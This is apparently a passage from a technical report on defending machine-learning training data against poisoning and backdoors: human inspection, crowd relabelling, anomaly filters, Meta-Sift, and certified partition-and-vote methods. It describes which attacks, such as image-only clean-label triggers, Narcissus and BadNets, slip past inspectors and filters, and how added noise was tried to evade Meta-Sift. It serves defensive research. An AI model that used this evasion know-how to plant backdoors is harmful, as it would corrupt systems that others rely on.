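A team knows where its images came from if it takes the photographs itself. If it has only scraped and purchased images, it must find some clean ones among them, and the obvious method is to have people inspect them.

Zeng and colleagues had 48 professional annotators from three data-labelling companies check images for poisoning. The researchers made 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and poisoned 100 images in each set, using a different attack for each set. Three annotators checked each set, and nobody checked more than one. The annotators saw each image with its label and decided whether the image was clean and the label fitted. They wrongly flagged 9% of the clean images.

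These error rates determine how much poison is left after inspection. If a share ρ of the images is poisoned, and inspectors miss a share *m* of the poisoned images and wrongly flag a share *f* of the clean ones, the contamination among the images they pass is

$$\frac{\rho m}{\rho m+(1-\rho)(1-f)}$$

| What the attacker changed | Poisoned images missed | Contamination before | Contamination after |
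|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 8.3% | 10% | 1.0% |
| Image and label | 10.8% | 10% | 1.3% |
| Image only | just over 86% | 10% | 9.5% |

Against image-only changes, inspection was almost useless. The annotators flagged about 14% of the altered images, compared with 9% of the clean ones.

Even the 1.3% contamination in the second row is too much for some defences. In the tests described earlier, I-BAU largely failed at 0.8% contamination, and one poisoned image in 100 ruined the frequency-based detector. A base set of 100 images with 1.3% contamination has a 73% chance of containing at least one poisoned image. Meta-Weight-Net would probably still work with the 1% of wrong labels in the first row, since it kept more than half of its benefit when 20% were wrong.

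Inspection works better when less of the data is poisoned. Suppose again that 500 of the team's 50,000 images are poisoned and the team draws 300 for validation. If annotators check the images first and make mistakes at the same rates as in the study, the chance that all 300 are clean rises from 5% to 70% for attacks that change both image and label, but only to 6% for attacks that change the image alone.

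Adding inspectors would not solve the second problem. Suppose the team keeps only images that every inspector passes, and the inspectors' mistakes are independent. Reducing contamination from 10% to 1% would then take about 44 inspectors, and the team would throw away more than 98% of the clean images.

The study used only CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 pixels wide. Alterations might be easier to see in larger images, but a clean-label attacker can choose how visible to make them.

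### Paying a crowd for labels

If only the labels are suspect, the team can ignore them and buy new ones. Roh and colleagues did this for COMPAS and Adult through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The FR-Train results on these datasets given earlier used the crowd's labels. The procedure had five steps:

1. Show a worker a person's recorded attributes and ask whether that person has a high income (for Adult) or will reoffend within two years (for COMPAS). The worker answers on a scale from 1 to 4.
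2. Include quizzes that teach the task, and questions that test how well the worker does it.
3. Discard the answers of workers who do badly.
4. Average up to 11 of the remaining answers for each person.
5. Compare the average with 2.5 to get a yes or no.

A clean validation set 5% the size of the training data would cost at most about $120 for COMPAS and $750 for Adult at three cents an answer, not counting fees or discarded answers.

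The resulting labels were about as accurate as the predictions of a simple model trained on true labels, which was right 66% of the time on COMPAS and 80% on Adult. So roughly a third of the COMPAS labels and a fifth of the Adult labels were wrong.

FR-Train still worked almost as well with them as with true labels. Accuracy fell from 67.4% to 67.0% on COMPAS and stayed at 80.9% on Adult. Fairness, measured as the ratio of the two sexes' positive rates, fell from 0.899 to 0.846 on COMPAS and from 0.864 to 0.847 on Adult.

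This is weaker support for using such labels to judge removals, because FR-Train uses the set as a reference during training, whereas RFC would treat each label as the correct answer. If a third of the labels were wrong at random, comparing two models would take about ten times as many examples as with perfect labels. The errors are also unlikely to be random, because the workers saw much the same attributes that a model is given. A model could therefore score higher by making the same mistakes as the workers.

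Relabeling also does not fix altered inputs. If a picture of a dog carries an attacker's trigger, every worker may correctly label it "dog", and it will enter the validation set with the trigger in place.

### When does a majority vote help?

Voting reduces mistakes that people make independently, if each person is right more than half the time. The table shows how often a majority is wrong when everyone has the same chance of error on every example. The first and last rows use the annotators' miss rates from the inspection study.

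| One person | Majority of 5 | Majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 10.8% | 1.1% | 0.05% |
| 20% | 5.8% | 1.2% |
| 40% | 31.7% | 24.7% |
| 86% | 97.8% | 99.8% |

In the last row, voting makes things worse. Most people miss the alteration, so the few who notice it are outvoted.

Real mistakes are rarely independent, because some examples are harder than others. Suppose individual workers are wrong 20% of the time, but most of those errors come from the 15% of examples that everyone gets wrong. A majority vote would still be wrong on that 15%, whether 11 or 1,000 workers voted. COMPAS has a more basic limit, because a person's recorded attributes do not determine whether that person will reoffend.

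Shared beliefs, like shared blind spots, can lead workers to agree on wrong labels. If most workers assume that women rarely earn high incomes, they will mislabel many of the women who do. Such errors would also distort RFC's fairness penalty. Agreement among workers is therefore poor evidence that their labels are right. The team would learn more by checking a sample against tax records or another source that does not depend on anyone's judgement.

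### Five automated filters

Software could also look for the clean examples. Zeng and colleagues used each of five existing methods for scoring how unusual an example is to select the 100 least suspicious images in every CIFAR-10 class. The table shows what percentage of the images chosen from the attacked class were clean.

| Filter | Cats labelled as dogs | Narcissus | Poison Frogs | BadNets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
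| Random choice | 83.3 | 90 | 90 | 66.7 |
| Distance from the class's average image | 92 | 90 | 90 | 63 |
| Distance from a typical image reconstructed from a trained model | 93.3 | 0 | 72.7 | 62 |
| Position along the main direction of spread | 82.7 | 94 | 87 | 76 |
| Early training loss | 69 | 82 | 92.4 | 67 |
| Influence of an example on its own loss | 72 | 88.3 | 91.7 | 70.3 |

Narcissus is a clean-label backdoor, Poison Frogs is a clean-label attack on a chosen input, and BadNets adds a small patch and changes the label. The five filters did worse than random choice in half of the 20 tests, and each did so against at least one attack.

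Models usually learn backdoored examples quickly, so the early-loss filter treats examples with a high loss as clean. But mislabelled examples also have a high loss. In another test, where 20% of all labels were wrong at random, about 90% of the images the filter selected as clean were mislabelled.

The filter that reconstructs a typical image selected only poisoned images when tested against the Narcissus attack. Narcissus optimises its trigger to push images strongly towards the target class, so the typical image reconstructed from the poisoned model probably contained the trigger.

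### How Meta-Sift finds clean examples

Zeng and colleagues' own algorithm, Meta-Sift, starts from a different observation. A model trained only on clean examples should do badly on poisoned ones, because their labels or inputs do not follow the same pattern. Meta-Sift therefore looks for the split of the data in which a model trained on one part has the largest possible loss on the other:

$$\max_B \sum_{i\notin B} L\big(\theta^*(B),z_i\big) \quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*(B)=\arg\min_\theta \sum_{j\in B} L(\theta,z_j)$$

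Here *B* is the part of the data used for training, $z_i$ is an example with its label, and *L* is the loss. *B* must contain more than half of the data, with equal numbers of examples from each class.

Suppose 10 of 100 images are mislabelled and the algorithm can leave out 10. If it leaves out 10 correctly labelled images, a model trained on the other 90 will probably predict most of the 10 labels correctly, so the loss on them will be low. If it leaves out the 10 mislabelled images, a model trained on the other 90 will predict different labels for nearly all of them, so the loss will be higher. The training set in this second split is clean.

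Trying every split is impossible, so Meta-Sift gives each example a weight between zero and one. As in Meta-Weight-Net, a small network computes the weight from the example's current loss. The procedure is:

1. Train a model on all the data for one pass, with every weight set to one.
2. Make a second pass in small batches. For each batch, try a training step with the current weights, adjust the weighting network to increase the loss on low-weight examples, and then take the real step with the new weights.
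3. Repeat the whole process with different random seeds, usually five times.
4. Show each trained pair of networks a randomly cropped, rotated, flipped or blurred copy of every image, and average the weights.
5. Keep the images with the highest average weights in each class.

Where Ren and colleagues' method needs clean examples, Meta-Sift assumes that poisoned examples are a minority and differ from the clean ones.

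With a target of 1,000 images, Meta-Sift selected no poisoned images under any of 12 attacks on CIFAR-10, even when 40% of the affected data was poisoned. It did equally well on traffic signs, faces and three small subsets of ImageNet. When half of the affected data was poisoned, 12% to 32% of the images it selected from that data were poisoned. I-BAU worked as well with the selected images as with ones known to be clean, but it barely weakened the attack when it used a random selection from the poisoned data.

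Larger selections are less reliable. In one CIFAR-10 test, Meta-Sift could select about 5,200 images before it made a mistake. Without the random cropping and other changes in step 4, it could select only 280.

Zeng and colleagues also tried adding noise to make poisoned images look clean to Meta-Sift, but it still selected 1,000 clean images. However, the noise cut the Narcissus attack's success rate from 100% to below 10%, so that test is weak evidence about whether an attacker could evade Meta-Sift and still do damage. The BadNets test is better evidence because that attack still succeeded about 90% of the time with the noise added.

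Meta-Sift may leave out clean but unusual images, such as a few night-time pictures, because they can also have a high loss. Zeng and colleagues suspect that the images it selects are more consistent than a random clean sample, which may be why some defences worked slightly better with them. This consistency is a disadvantage when the images are used as a validation set to compare removals. Two models will probably agree on almost all of the most typical images, so the set will contain few examples that can distinguish them, and its accuracy figures will be too high.

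### A clean subset is not a removal list

In October 2026, Han and colleagues tried using Meta-Sift's ranking to delete poisoned examples. They started with 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, 500 of them poisoned, and removed the 1,000 ranked lowest. In nine settings, the average number of poisoned images removed ranged from 24 to 105, or at most 21% of the poison. Removing 1,000 images at random would have caught about ten, so the ranking was informative, but the attacks still succeeded in 15% to 60% of trials.

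Finding some clean data is much easier than finding all the poison, so this does not contradict Meta-Sift's perfect score. If the 500 poisoned images were spread evenly over the lower half of a ranking, the top 1,000 images would all be clean, but the bottom 1,000 would contain only 20 poisoned images. The team would have to delete 25,000 images to remove all the poison.

Han and colleagues did not report whether the top of Meta-Sift's ranking was clean in their tests, and two of their three attacks were not among the 12 that Zeng and colleagues used. For those two attacks, there is no direct evidence that the set Meta-Sift selects would be safe.

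### Voting instead of cleaning

Some defences avoid the problem by limiting the influence of any one training example. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, split the training set into *k* separate parts, train one model on each, and let the models vote on each new input. Each example is in only one part, so adding or deleting it can change at most one vote.

A fixed formula, such as the sum of an image's pixel values, assigns each example to a part based only on that example. An attacker who inserts new examples therefore cannot move other people's examples between parts.

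If the winning class gets $n_1$ votes and another class *c* gets $n_c$, no attack that adds or deletes at most

$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_1-\max_c(n_c+t_c)}{2}\right\rfloor$$

training examples can change the answer. The term $t_c$ is one if class *c* would win a tie and zero otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down.

Suppose 50 models vote on a picture, with 32 for "ship", 13 for "aeroplane" and five for other classes, and "aeroplane" wins ties. The formula gives (32 − 14)/2 = 9. Nine planted images could at worst switch nine votes from "ship" to "aeroplane", leaving "ship" ahead by 23 to 22, but a tenth could reverse the result. Altering an existing image counts as both a deletion and an addition, because the altered image may land in a different part, so the result is safe against only four alterations.

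The guarantee holds for any kind of poison, including clean-label attacks that no inspector would notice. It also covers backdoors, as Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, point out, provided that the trigger would not fool the models without poisoned training data. But it promises only that the answer is the same as it would have been without the attack. That answer may still be wrong, and on difficult tasks it often is:

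| Parts of CIFAR-10 | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated for at least half of test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |

The last column counts only images that the vote classifies correctly. For comparison, the network that Zeng and colleagues trained on all of CIFAR-10 was 95% accurate, though its design was also more modern. With 50 parts, each model is trained on only about 1,000 images. Using more parts raises the highest possible guarantee, which is about *k*/2, but makes the models so weak that they often vote for different classes.

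On handwritten digits, which are much easier to learn, splitting the data into 3,000 parts still gave 93.4% accuracy and tolerated 509 changes for at least half of the test images. The team's task is probably closer to CIFAR-10. A vote among 50 models might withstand five planted images, or 0.01% of the team's data, but would not be guaranteed to withstand 500.

Splitting the data affects small groups most. COMPAS contains 189 Hispanic defendants who reoffended, so even using all of them, a split into 50 parts would leave fewer than four per part on average.

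The computing required is moderate. Wang and Feizi trained 16 narrower networks on a low-resolution version of ImageNet in 2.9 hours in total, compared with 5.3 hours for one full-sized network. Answering took nearly six times as long as with the single network, because every model has to process every input.

### How much can voting improve?

Wang, Levine and Feizi conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) that if the best learning method needs *n* clean examples to answer correctly, no defence can tolerate more than *N*/*n* poisoned examples in a training set of *N*, up to a constant factor. The intuition is that with *N*/*n* poisoned examples, a random sample of *n* contains one on average. They prove the conjecture for several simplified problems.

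If the conjecture is true, partition-and-vote is already close to the best possible defence for a given learning method, and improving it requires a method that can learn from fewer examples. Wang, Levine and Feizi achieved this by training on more varied distortions of each image. This roughly doubled the number of changes the defence tolerated on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled it on traffic signs, with similar accuracy.

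The gain is much larger if the attacker can change only labels. All the models can then share features learned from all the images without using their labels, and each model needs its own part of the data only to learn which label goes with which kind of image. With CIFAR-10 split into 1,000 parts, Levine and Feizi's version was 89% accurate and tolerated 392 flipped labels for at least half of the test images. Features from a pretrained model should also help against other kinds of poison, if the team trusts the model's source.

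Later work changes how the data are divided or how the guarantee is calculated. *Improved Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) splits the data into smaller pieces and combines copies of them into overlapping training sets. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends the method to graphs, such as networks of linked documents. Its general form can include data known to be clean but does not require any.

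The original guarantee assumes that one flipped label is enough to change a model's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates how many flips it would take for certain very wide networks, which gives a stronger guarantee when the training data is split into few parts. In one CIFAR-10 test, a vote among ten models tolerated 219 flipped labels for half of the correctly classified images, compared with 173 for a vote among 1,000 models.

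A single model trained on all the data did better than its own partitioned version, and some of its correct answers on CIFAR-10 were guaranteed to stay correct with up to 1,000 labels flipped. Splitting the data may therefore be unnecessary when a model's predictions are already hard to change. However, the calculation covers only flipped labels, and it is exact only for infinitely wide networks. Mohgaonkar and colleagues still describe partition methods as the state of the art for guarantees against poisoning in general.

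### Does tuning bring the validation set back?

Levine and Feizi's guarantee requires the team to fix the number of parts, the assignment formula and the training method in advance. If the team tries 50, 100 and 250 parts and keeps the number with the best validation score, poisoned validation examples could change that choice. Changing the number of parts would change the data used to train every model, so one planted example could affect all the votes.

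Settings that affect only one model are easier to tune safely. Each model can set aside some of its own part of the data for validation and use it to choose, for example, when to stop training. A poisoned example can then corrupt both the training and the tuning of that model, but it can still change only one vote. However, this leaves each model with even less training data.

The number of parts affects all the models, so the team has to choose it in some other way. It could copy a number that worked on a similar public dataset. Wang and Feizi suggest dividing the size of the training set by the number of examples the task requires, the same ratio as in the conjecture. The team could also compare different numbers of parts on a small clean set, because the differences in results are large. If the 50-model and 250-model votes disagreed on 40% of images, about 140 clean examples would usually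 be enough to detect the 14.5-point gap in the CIFAR-10 table.

Once the models are trained, the team can calculate the guarantee for any new input by counting votes, without knowing the correct label. But it still needs trusted labels to find out how often the votes are right.
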